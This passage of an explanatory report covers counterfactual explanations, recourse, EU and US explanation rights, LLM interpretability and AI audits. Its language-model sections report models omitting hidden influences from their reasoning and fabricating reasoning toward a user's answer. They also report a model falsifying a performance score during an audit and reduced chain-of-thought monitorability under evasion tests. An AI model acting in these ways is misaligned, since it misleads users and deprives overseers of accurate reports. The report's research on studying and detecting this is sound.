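For example, an applicant with a steady income, high debt and a short credit history might score 50. Low debt would raise the score to 80, and a long history would raise it to 60. The formula above picks the long history because it penalises a score of 80 for overshooting the target. But the applicant might pay off a debt within months, and cannot speed up a credit history. If the developers count any score of 60 or more as a success, the two changes tie and someone still has to choose between them.

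Wachter and colleagues suggest giving people several different counterfactuals and considering which facts the recipients can change. Their algorithm can find these counterfactuals by starting from different random points. Having several makes the explanation more useful, but the company still decides which ones to send. A lender that would rather not discuss one of its criteria could leave out the counterfactuals that mention it and still send only true statements.

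The nearest counterfactual may also describe something that could never exist. In image recognition, much the same calculation produces adversarial examples, which are pictures altered so slightly that people barely notice, yet enough to change the network's answer. Knowing that those pixel changes would have changed the answer tells a person almost nothing. Wachter and colleagues accepted that counterfactuals were not yet reliable explanations for images.

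### From explanation to advice

A counterfactual changes some facts and holds the rest fixed, but people often can't change one part of their lives without changing others. Suppose the refused applicant finds steady work by moving to a country where lenders cannot see their old credit record. They gain 30 points for income but lose 10 for history, and their new score of 50 is still too low for a loan, even though the bank's explanation was true and they followed it.

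Wachter and colleagues deliberately left causal models out of their counterfactual explanations because they thought accurate ones too difficult to build and to explain to the public, and because some uses don't need them. For example, a loan applicant who learns that a higher income would have brought approval may realise that the bank recorded the wrong income. Advice on what to change does need a causal model. In their second experiment, a network predicted diabetes, and the counterfactual for one woman was a different insulin level. That describes the network's behaviour, and a doctor should not read it as a prescription.

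Research on algorithmic recourse tries to recommend actions that would work. In *Algorithmic Recourse*, Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) searched for the smallest set of actions instead of the nearest input. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes their method, which uses a causal model to work out what else each action would change.

For example, imagine a second lender that approves anyone whose salary plus twice their savings reaches 70,000. An applicant earns 30,000 and has saved 12,000, for a total of 54,000. If savings stayed the same, they would need a salary of 46,000. But suppose people save 300 of every extra 1,000 they earn. The calculation then has three steps:

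1. Abduction: work out what is particular to this applicant. Their salary accounts for 9,000 of their savings, so the other 3,000 comes from their own habits or circumstances.
2. Action: change the salary, say to 40,000.
3. Prediction: recalculate whatever depends on it. Savings become 12,000 + 3,000 = 15,000, and the total is 40,000 + 30,000 = 70,000.

A raise of 10,000 is therefore enough, when the ordinary counterfactual asked for 16,000.

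This answer depends on the savings rate. If people save only 100 of every extra 1,000, the applicant's savings reach 13,000, the total is 66,000 and the lender refuses again. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* reports a proof that nobody can guarantee recourse without the full causal model, which is often unavailable. *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (2020) takes a probabilistic approach instead. Methods of this kind require knowledge of which facts affect which, but not by how much, and look for actions that will probably succeed. In the example, a salary of 43,400 would bring approval at either savings rate, but it is 3,400 more than the applicant needs if the higher rate is correct.

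### When the model or the applicant changes

Good advice can also become outdated. Finding steady work might take the refused applicant a year, and by then the bank may have retrained its model or raised its threshold. If the threshold were now 65, the applicant would be refused again with 60 points. Nearest counterfactuals are especially vulnerable to this because they recommend changes that would take the applicant only just past the threshold. *A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) cites several studies of how to make recourse more robust. A lender could build in a safety margin, but it would then ask some applicants to do more than they need to. It could also promise to honour its advice for a fixed period and bear the losses if the advice turned out to be wrong.

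Lenders also worry about gaming. One counterfactual reveals little about a model, but people can compare letters. Suppose the bank's letters list every change that would bring approval on its own. The refused applicant's letter lists only a steady income. The letter to the applicant with a steady income but high debt and a short history lists lower debt and a longer history, either of which would be enough. Anyone who sees both letters, and assumes that no advantage ever counts against an applicant, can work out the bank's whole policy, which is to require a steady income and either low debt or a long history.

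Whether explaining a loan decision harms the bank depends on how applicants use the explanation. Someone who finds a steady job has probably become more likely to repay, while someone who persuades a relative to put them on a payroll has changed only the record. The bank can reduce this kind of deception by checking evidence of income or relying less on facts that are easy to fake. Keeping the reasons secret also protects it from false records, but prevents honest applicants from improving their chances.

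### What the GDPR promises

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to decisions made by a computer alone if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions apply when a contract requires the decision, the law authorises it or the person explicitly consents to it. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

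Articles 13 and 14 require organisations to tell people about such automated decisions when obtaining their data, and Article 15 lets people ask for the information later. All three entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The word "explanation" appears only in recital 71, which is part of the law's non-binding preamble.

Lawyers and computer scientists argued for years about whether the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation. In 2016, Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman wrote that it would effectively create a "right to explanation". Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied that no binding right existed, because legislators had mentioned explanation only in the recital, and Articles 13 to 15 covered how a system works in general, not the reasons for a particular decision. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles disagreed, arguing that information is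 meaningful only if it helps people exercise their rights, and that the articles therefore do create a right to explanation.

There was also doubt about who makes an automated decision. A credit agency could say that it only calculates a score and that the bank decides. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) resolved most of this doubt in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. As Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains, the court held that the score itself counts as an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to make or end a contract.

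### A phone contract for €10 a month

The CJEU considered explanations of automated decisions in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile operator had refused a customer, identified as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit as too poor. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the assessment, but the company went to court, claiming that its method was a trade secret. It had told CK only that it gave certain data about her "equal weighting", and had sent her a score that suggested very good credit.

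The CJEU held that Article 15 of the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of the result. The company must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, in a concise and intelligible form. The court thus rejected the view that the GDPR contains no binding right to an explanation. Because the explanation must cover what was "actually applied", a plausible post-hoc account that misdescribes the model would not satisfy the requirement.

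According to the court, neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The company must still explain the calculation, however complex it is. If the invented bank sent applicants only its formula, a court might well find that inadequate.

The court then came close to endorsing counterfactuals, saying that a national court could find it sufficient to tell people how far different data would have led to a different result. It did not require this kind of explanation, and the national court still has to judge each one. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (2020) notes that organisations already wanted to use counterfactual explanations because they are easy to understand and help with GDPR compliance.

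If a company claims that information is a trade secret, the CJEU requires it to give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the customer may see. The company can't refuse access simply by claiming secrecy, and Austria can't have a general rule that excludes access whenever a trade secret is at stake.

Customers therefore depend on officials to catch a false explanation. An expert appointed by the Vienna court had wanted CK to receive other people's scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the company's explanation. Under the ruling, other people's personal data go to the authority or court first, as trade secrets do.

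### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR right covers only decisions that count as fully automated, so it may not apply if a loan officer genuinely weighs a score along with other evidence. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, fills part of this gap by covering decisions based on the output of certain high-risk systems, even if a person makes the final decision. These include systems that assess creditworthiness, job applications and claims for public benefits.

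People can use the right in Article 86 if a decision has legal or similarly significant effects and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation that used the system must give them "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so the GDPR remains the main route for fully automated decisions.

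The right to reasons in Article 86 of the AI Act formally applies already, but its practical start is uncertain. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The amended text, set out in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), keeps 2 August 2026 as the general starting date and doesn't list Article 86 among the exceptions.

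But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the Omnibus postponed the rules for classifying them. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the systems discussed here. A bank could argue that none of its systems is legally high-risk until then. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers to a list in an annex that plainly includes credit scoring. The amended text doesn't settle the point, so cautious applicants will rely on the GDPR where they can.

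While the Omnibus was still under negotiation, Soares (2026) reported in *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* that high-risk systems already on the market before the new deadlines would not have to comply unless someone significantly modified them. If that exemption also covers Article 86, a bank could keep using an old scoring system without ever owing anyone an explanation under the AI Act.

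### Adverse-action notices in the United States

Since the 1970s, American lenders have had a legal duty to explain credit refusals. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses credit must either state its specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. Saying only that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough. The duty applies whether a person, a scorecard or a neural network made the decision.

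The rules don't require a counterfactual. A lender can give "income" as a reason without saying how much income would have been enough. Lenders also have some freedom in choosing the reasons, because the official commentary on Regulation B allows them to compare an applicant with people who only just passed or with all applicants. At the invented bank, the people who only just pass have a steady income, high debt and a long history. The refused applicant differs from them only in income, so the notice would list only income. A comparison with the average applicant would add debt as a second reason. The reasons therefore depend on the baseline, as Shapley values do.

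The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) told lenders in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that they must give specific reasons even if they use complex algorithms. FedFin's *AI Adverse-Action Requirements* adds that lenders remain responsible when another company supplies the model. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), the CFPB considered whether lenders that use AI can rely on the checklist of reasons in the bureau's sample forms.

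The bureau withdrew the 2022 circular and dozens of other documents on 12 May 2025, according to the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* list. The withdrawal removed an official interpretation, but the duty to give reasons remains because it comes from the Act and Regulation B. Venable's *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents* (2025) advises companies to follow the underlying law and warns that federal and state enforcement and private lawsuits will continue. A lender that told applicants its model was too complex to explain would therefore still take a serious legal risk.

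### Who carries the burden

Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale argued in 2017 that a right to explanation was probably the wrong remedy. An individual right leaves people harmed by a bad automated decision to challenge it themselves, and most of them lack the time, money and expertise to do so. It can also make a system look accountable when hardly anyone can use the right. Edwards and Veale put more hope in duties on the organisations that build and run these systems.

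The laws differ in how much they ask of the applicant:

| Law | Decisions covered | Who has to act first |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | Fully automated decisions, including scores on which lenders rely heavily | The applicant, by asking |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Decisions based on certain high-risk systems, even if a person decides | The applicant, by asking |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Credit refusals, however the lender reaches them | The lender, by sending a notice |

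CK's case supports Edwards and Veale, because few people would fight as long as she did over a €10 phone contract. An Austrian court ruled in her favour in October 2019. More than five years later she had a landmark judgment, but the Vienna court still had to decide what the company must tell her.

One reply is that companies should send counterfactuals without waiting for a request, as Wachter and colleagues wanted. American notices show that lenders can do something similar on a large scale. Automatic explanations save applicants time and require no expertise, but they don't help someone who can't make the suggested change. A person who has looked for steady work for a year learns little from a letter that recommends it, and the letter doesn't address whether the bank should refuse everyone without a steady income.

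Individual cases can also help people who never go to court. After CK's case, credit agencies across the EU owe explanations to everyone they score this way, and companies can't refuse on grounds of secrecy alone. Duties on organisations are better for finding patterns such as racial bias, but they can miss individual mistakes. An audit of thousands of loans would probably overlook one applicant whose steady income the bank had failed to record. A letter that gave income as the reason would let the applicant spot the mistake and send a payslip.

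## Explaining language models

The methods above suit a model with a short list of inputs and one output. The invented bank might instead give an applicant's whole file, including letters and bank statements, to a large language model (LLM) and ask it for a written recommendation. An LLM is a neural network that developers train on huge amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. It writes by repeatedly predicting a token and adding it to the text.

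If the file has 2,000 tokens and the recommendation has 300, feature attribution for every output token produces 600,000 numbers, and few of them mean much alone. Mumuni and Mumuni make the same point about image models, where a single pixel gives no relevant clue to the decision. Shapley values also require a number to divide up, but a recommendation is text. An analyst can explain the probability of the word "refuse", but the model could have expressed the refusal in dozens of other ways.

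An LLM also offers something the loan formula couldn't, which is that people can ask it for its reasons.

### The model's own account

Afroogh and colleagues call an LLM's justification of its own output a self-explanation. When a user asks for one after the answer, the model generates it like any other text, by predicting likely tokens. It has learned from many human explanations what a good one sounds like. Nothing in this process ensures that the explanation reflects the calculation that produced the answer, but readers may well rely on it because it is fluent.

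Reasoning that the model writes before its answer, known as chain-of-thought, is more likely to be faithful than an explanation written afterwards. Each token becomes part of the input for the next, so the written steps can affect the answer. Developers now train "reasoning models" to write long chains of thought.

In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues tested whether a model's written reasoning steps affect its answer by cutting the reasoning short or inserting mistakes and checking whether the answer changed. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) notes that models could still reach the correct answer after such changes, which suggests that they didn't need all of the written steps. The effect varied considerably by task, so a model may depend on its written reasoning for some kinds of questions and hardly at all for others.

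### The hint test

Researchers can also check whether the reasoning leaves out something that influenced the answer:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as "a Stanford professor believes the answer is B".
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the option in the hint.
4. Count how often the written reasoning acknowledges the hint.

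If a hint changes 20 answers and the reasoning acknowledges it in 5 of them, the rate is 25%. An auditor could test the bank's LLM the same way, by adding "the branch manager has doubts about this applicant" to files the model had approved. If the model then recommends refusal but its reasoning mentions only income and debt, the bank would be giving the applicant a false explanation.

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. They biased the prompts, for example by attributing an answer to an authority or arranging the answers in a pattern, and found that ordinary models prompted to reason in steps followed the bias without mentioning it. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The unfaithful reasoning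 tended to be longer than the faithful reasoning. Training that rewarded correct answers improved the rates somewhat, but the improvement soon levelled off.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, applied the test to 12 reasoning models with published parameters. He used 498 questions, and hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The rate at which models acknowledged the hints ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and was not strongly related to model size.

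Young graded the reasoning in two ways. In one, another LLM judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. In the other, a program searched for telltale phrases such as "the professor said" and passed only the unclear cases to a panel of three LLMs.

| Hint | Acknowledged, according to the single judge | Acknowledged, according to the phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
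| A professor favours this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question list it as correct | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone took it from the answer key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The large gap for the professor probably arises because the phrase search counts any mention of the hint. A model that writes "the professor says B, but let me work it out" and then finds a convenient argument for B has mentioned the hint without stating that it followed it. The choice of grader also changes which model ranks first. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B ranks first with 98.9% under the phrase search and panel, but seventh with 68.3% under the single judge.

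DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in Anthropic's study and 74.8% in Young's, but these results don't show that models became more candid between 2025 and 2026. Young thinks the difference comes from his more explicit hints, changes to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. A percentage from a hint test therefore means little without the wording of the hints and the grading rules. Still, both studies found that models often omit an influence on their answers. In both, the researchers knew which influence to look for because they had planted it.

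Using keywords alone, Young also found some acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. He interprets this gap as systematic suppression, but an answer of a few lines leaves out most of the reasoning anyway. Whichever explanation is right, a customer who sees only the answer doesn't learn about the hint.

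Planted hints are artificial, so *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tested models on ordinary questions without them. One sign of unfaithful reasoning is that a model argues well for contradictory answers. For example, it might answer yes both when asked whether one river is longer than another and when asked whether it is shorter, with a different argument each time. Reasoning models were more faithful than other models, but not entirely faithful.

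All of these tests compare texts with other texts. They can expose a false explanation, but passing them shows only that a model's outputs are consistent. Researchers have to examine the model's internal workings to find out what it computed.

### Features and circuits

An LLM's individual neurons, the small units that do its arithmetic, are hard to interpret because one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. Researchers think this happens because a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, therefore trained a second network to imitate the first one's neurons using a much larger set of units called features, of which only about a hundred are active at any token. Training minimises

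error in imitating the neurons + λ × penalty for active features,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. This is much like the complexity penalty that developers use to keep a decision tree short. Researchers then label each feature by reading the passages that activate it. One might respond to Texas, another to requests for a capital city.

On a small 18-layer model, the best version of the imitation predicted the same next token as the original in only 50% of cases, excluding tokens that were easy to predict. To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add correction terms that make the imitation's output match the original's exactly. They also copy the original's attention patterns, which determine how it moves information between tokens. They can then draw an attribution graph, in which arrows show how strongly each active feature raises or lowers the others and the output.

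Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku with 30 million features. They gave it the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". It might have memorised a similar sentence, or it might have worked out the state first. In the graph:

1. "Dallas" activates features for Texas.
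2. "Capital" activates features that favour naming a capital city.
3. Both groups activate features that favour the word "Austin".
4. A shortcut also runs directly from the Dallas features to the Austin ones.

The graph describes the imitation, so the researchers had to test it on the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features, barely changed the features for naming a capital, and led the model to name other state capitals. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that Claude used the state as an intermediate step, although the shortcut contributed too.

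In a similar medical example, the prompt described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, a headache and pain under the ribs, and asked which other symptom to check for. Claude suggested visual disturbances. The graph contained features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt never named. When the researchers suppressed those features, Claude instead suggested asking about decreased appetite, which fits a rival diagnosis of a bile duct disorder. A doctor could compare such a graph with their own reasoning, but the researchers caution that this was one textbook case and that doctors still need to check a model's medical answers.

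The same method can test written reasoning. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude for a result that required multiplying cos(23423) by 5, and told it that the user had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8 (the true value, in radians, is about 0.76), as if it had calculated it, but the graph showed that it had divided the user's 4 by 5. When the researchers changed the user's answer, the written reasoning changed to arrive at the new one. A hint test would have detected the answer's influence, but the graph showed how the model used it.

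Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying insight from graphs like these for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Cutting a graph down to a readable size typically removes nine-tenths of its features and a fifth of the behaviour it explains, and what remains can still have tens of thousands of arrows. The method copies the model's attention patterns, so it can't explain why the model attended to the user's 4. A graph can also include indirect steps that don't exist in the original model.

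Organisations other than Anthropic now use the method. Neuronpedia, a site for this kind of research, has published replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other groups. But a bank couldn't yet give every refused applicant an attribution graph, because experts have to interpret each graph and three in four attempts may reveal little.

### What a model is ready to put into words

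Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the internal activity that a model can report. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, starts from gradients, as saliency maps do. At each layer ℓ it computes

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ],

where h_ℓ is the model's internal activity at that layer and h_final is its activity at the last layer, from which it chooses the next token. The average covers many positions in 1,000 texts. A gradient from one text would mix up what the activity generally leads the model to write with what it happens to do in that text, and averaging removes most of the second effect. The result is a ranked list of words that the activity makes the model more likely to write, now or later.

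Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" ranked high among the model's internal patterns just before it answered "soccer". Replacing that pattern with the one for rugby made the model answer "rugby". In another experiment, the prompt asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. Replacing the internal pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6, although neither word appeared in the text.

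The researchers call the collection of such patterns the J-space. It never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in the model's internal activity. To test whether activity outside the J-space could also change what the model reported, they split the model's representation of each concept into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. Swapping the inside part put the new word among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with only 5% for the outside part, which was more than ten times as large.

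An experiment by Gurnee's team may help explain why self-explanations go wrong. The team gave Claude a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When asked to name the language, the model answered French, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when told to continue the passage. Its report depended on a different representation from its writing. If the same is true of a loan recommendation, a model could describe its reportable activity accurately and still leave out other factors that affected the decision.

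The lens can also reveal things that a model doesn't write. During an audit before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the model falsified a performance score instead of improving the system it was working on, and "manipulation" appeared in the J-space as it typed the numbers. The word seems to fit, but single words leave room for interpretation, and "manipulating data" can also mean ordinary processing. The lens misses many concepts that take more than one token, and its results are mostly noise in the first third of the network. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic's tests of its own models, but the company has released its code, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model.

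### Citations and influential training data

An LLM can also support its answer by citing a document. Often, software searches a collection of documents and adds the relevant passages to the prompt, and the model writes an answer with links to them. Suppose a benefits office's chatbot tells a claimant that her savings are above the limit and links to the regulation. She can open the link and check the limit, whereas few claimants could check an attribution graph.

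But a correct citation doesn't show how the model produced the answer. The model may have learned the rule in training and added a link that happened to fit. Claude could name Austin as the capital of Texas without reading any document, and a link to an encyclopaedia would still be a correct citation. To find out whether the chatbot used the regulation, someone can change the limit in the passage and run the model again. If the answer changes to match, the model used the passage, and if it doesn't, the original passage supported the answer but played little or no part in producing it.

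Correct citations can also mislead people about the reason for a decision. The bank's LLM might refuse an applicant because of the branch manager's doubts but cite a real overdraft on page 3 of the bank statement. The applicant could confirm the overdraft but still not know why the bank refused the loan.

Other researchers try to trace an answer back to the training data. They define a document's influence as how much the output would change if developers had trained the model without it. Retraining a large model for every document would take far too much computation, so researchers estimate the change from gradients. The most influential document may not be the one that best supports the answer. If thousands of pages state that Austin is the capital of Texas, leaving out any one of them would barely change the output, so each has almost no influence. A high influence suggests where a mistake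 may have come from, which is useful to a developer who can correct the data, but it doesn't show what the model computed from that data when it answered.

### What developers said in 2026

Developers also read a model's written reasoning to catch misbehaviour. Incomplete reasoning can still be useful for this, as when a model writes down a plan to cheat but omits much else. Researchers use the term "monitorability" for how well someone can detect misbehaviour by reading the reasoning. According to Gizmodo, several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that described written reasoning as a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI agents.

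OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, which the company released on 3 September, reported that the model was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and that its reasoning was less likely to contain incriminating information. This evidence came largely from tests in which OpenAI had instructed the model to evade monitoring. In broader tests, Astra violated safety and security restrictions less often than Sol did. Finding nothing suspicious in Astra's reasoning is therefore somewhat weaker evidence of good behaviour than it was for Sol, although the behaviour itself may have improved. OpenAI still wants to preserve chain-of-thought monitoring, but it concluded that auditors also need other methods.

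In July, Anthropic had given a similar reason for its research, writing that much of a model's reasoning happens silently. It presented the Jacobian lens as an imperfect way to read some of that reasoning.

New designs could reduce how much a model needs to write down. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped Transformers, which run text through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computing between written words. Several safety experts told the magazine they were less worried about Astra than about the precedent. They expected other companies to copy the technique and extend it until people could no longer read a model's reasoning steps at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the forecasting organisation AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry-wide standard for keeping reasoning readable. Without readable reasoning, investigators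 would lose one of the records they can consult after an incident.

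## Holding developers and deployers to account: records, audits and investigations

Investigators can use a company's records only if the company keeps them and hands them over. Learning why a system failed also achieves little if nobody has to answer for it. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, such as a bank or a welfare office, has to explain and justify its conduct. The forum, such as a court, a parliament or an audit office, can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

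The consequences needn't be legal penalties. In many countries an ombudsman has no formal power to punish but can still get people redress, and bad publicity can damage a career. But Bovens required that some consequence be possible, because otherwise the actor is only supplying information. Publishing information doesn't meet his definition either, since nobody in particular has to examine it.

A forum needs more than an explanation of the model. When the invented bank tells the refused applicant that a steady income would have brought approval, it explains only its calculation. A court might also want to know why the bank set the threshold at 60, whether anyone tested the formula on people with irregular earnings, and who decided to keep using it after customers complained. Explanation software can't recover these facts from the model, because they concern the bank's conduct.

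A body that holds developers and deployers to account does not always need an explanation of the model. For example, a regulator that finds a suspicious gap in a bank's refusal rates between ethnic groups can demand that the bank justify it.

### What developers and deployers write down

In 2018, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that the creators of a dataset write a datasheet for it, stating why they collected the data, whom it covers, how they labelled it and which uses it doesn't suit. In 2019, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed a similar document for trained models, the model card, in which developers state the intended use and report test results separately for different groups of people.

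Suppose the bank's formula predicts repayment correctly for 90% of salaried applicants and 70% of the self-employed, who make up a tenth of the total. A card that gives only the overall figure, 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 70% = 88%, is accurate but doesn't show that the formula works less well for the self-employed. The developer chooses which groups to report, and readers usually can't check the figures because they have neither the model nor the test data.

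The organisation that plans to use a system writes an impact assessment, and should finish it before the system goes live. The assessment covers the system's purpose, the people the system could harm, and the measures meant to protect them. A data protection officer or a regulator can review it. Its main weakness is that it is a forecast, usually made by an organisation that wants the project to go ahead.

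Logs are records software makes automatically as it runs. For each decision, the bank's log might contain the applicant's data, the score, the version of the model and the name of any loan officer who overrode it, so an auditor could run the case again. If the bank retrains its model every month but doesn't log the version, nobody can reproduce a refusal from last spring. *Pramana* (2026) notes that anyone auditing black-box hiring software has to reconstruct each candidate's score from logs after the fact, and proposes that systems store the evidence for each claim as they go along.

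### Who gets to look inside

In an internal audit, employees examine a system that their own company is building. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues proposed in 2020 that internal auditors follow a product throughout its development, collecting documents and testing the system. These auditors can see nearly everything and find a fault before it hurts anyone. But they work for the company, whose managers can ignore the findings and keep them secret.

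Outside auditors are more independent, but what they find depends on what the company lets them see. At the invented bank, different kinds of access would have these results:

| Access | What the auditor can do | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box access: submit made-up applications and see the decisions | Try all eight combinations of the three facts and work out the policy | Whether the bank treats real applicants the same way |
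| Records of real decisions | Compare approval rates between groups | Why the rates differ |
| The formula, the code and the training data | Find the interaction term and check how the bank chose the points | Whether loan officers follow the formula |
| All of the above, plus interviews with staff | Find out who knew about a problem, and when | Anything that staff conceal and the records omit |

Eight applications are enough only because the bank uses three yes-or-no facts. With 20 such facts, an auditor would need over a million. A dishonest bank could also detect the made-up applications and answer them with a harmless model, the trick that Slack and colleagues used against LIME and SHAP. Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit, and that auditors also need the model's internals and information about how developers built it.

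Auditors have to know that a system exists before they can examine it. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026) reports that New York City relies on its agencies to declare their own AI tools. Governments can also be slow to release the information they have. *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* (Feathers, 2023) describes how reporters investigating Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model got key information because officials sent it to them by accident.

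### New York's audits of hiring software

New York City was the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Since July 2023, under its Local Law 144, employers may use such software only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates that they use the software.

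The audit compares selection rates. Suppose an employer's software chooses people for interview:

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Ratio to the highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 400 | 120 | 30% | 1.00 |
| Women | 250 | 55 | 22% | 0.73 |

The women's ratio is 22/30, or 0.73. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. Selecting five more women, for a total of 60 out of 250, would have raised their rate to 24% and the ratio to exactly 0.8. Local Law 144 requires the employer to publish the ratio but sets no minimum, so the employer could report 0.73 and keep using the software, although other discrimination laws would still apply.

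An auditor can calculate the ratio from who applied and who was selected, without understanding the model. For the same reason, the auditor can't tell from the ratio whether the software is at fault or the applicants differed in some relevant way. The ratio is also unreliable for small groups. If ten people from one ethnic group apply and the software selects two, the ratio of their selection rate to the men's rate of 30% is 0.67. If it selects one more, the ratio is 1.

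Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, list data reliability and demographic coverage among the practical problems with these audits. Their firm sells auditing software, so it has an interest in more thorough testing, but *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) also found much unsettled, because the city's rules largely let the auditor decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

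For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found published audit reports from only 18 (about 5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (about 3%). The other employers didn't necessarily break the law. Many may not use software the law covers, and *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) points out that employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to them. An employer whose recruiters look at the software's scores can conclude that the recruiters make the decisions, so it needs no audit. For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners and concluded that the law had not created an effective auditing system, partly because it doesn't clearly define the software it covers or what makes an auditor independent.

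The number of audits did grow. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, found 116 audits that employers had made public by early November 2024, though these were very difficult to find.

A forum also has to act on what it finds. In December 2025, New York's state comptroller published an audit of the city department that enforces Local Law 144, the city's AI hiring law. The comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide for employers, reports that the department had found one potential violation among 32 companies, while the comptroller's staff found 17 among the same companies. An employer that skips the audit the law requires runs little risk until the department adopts the comptroller's recommendations.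 The department has promised to adopt most of them, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

### Amsterdam's readable welfare model

Amsterdam tried much harder. Dutch officials had reason to be careful, because the national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits, and officials had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

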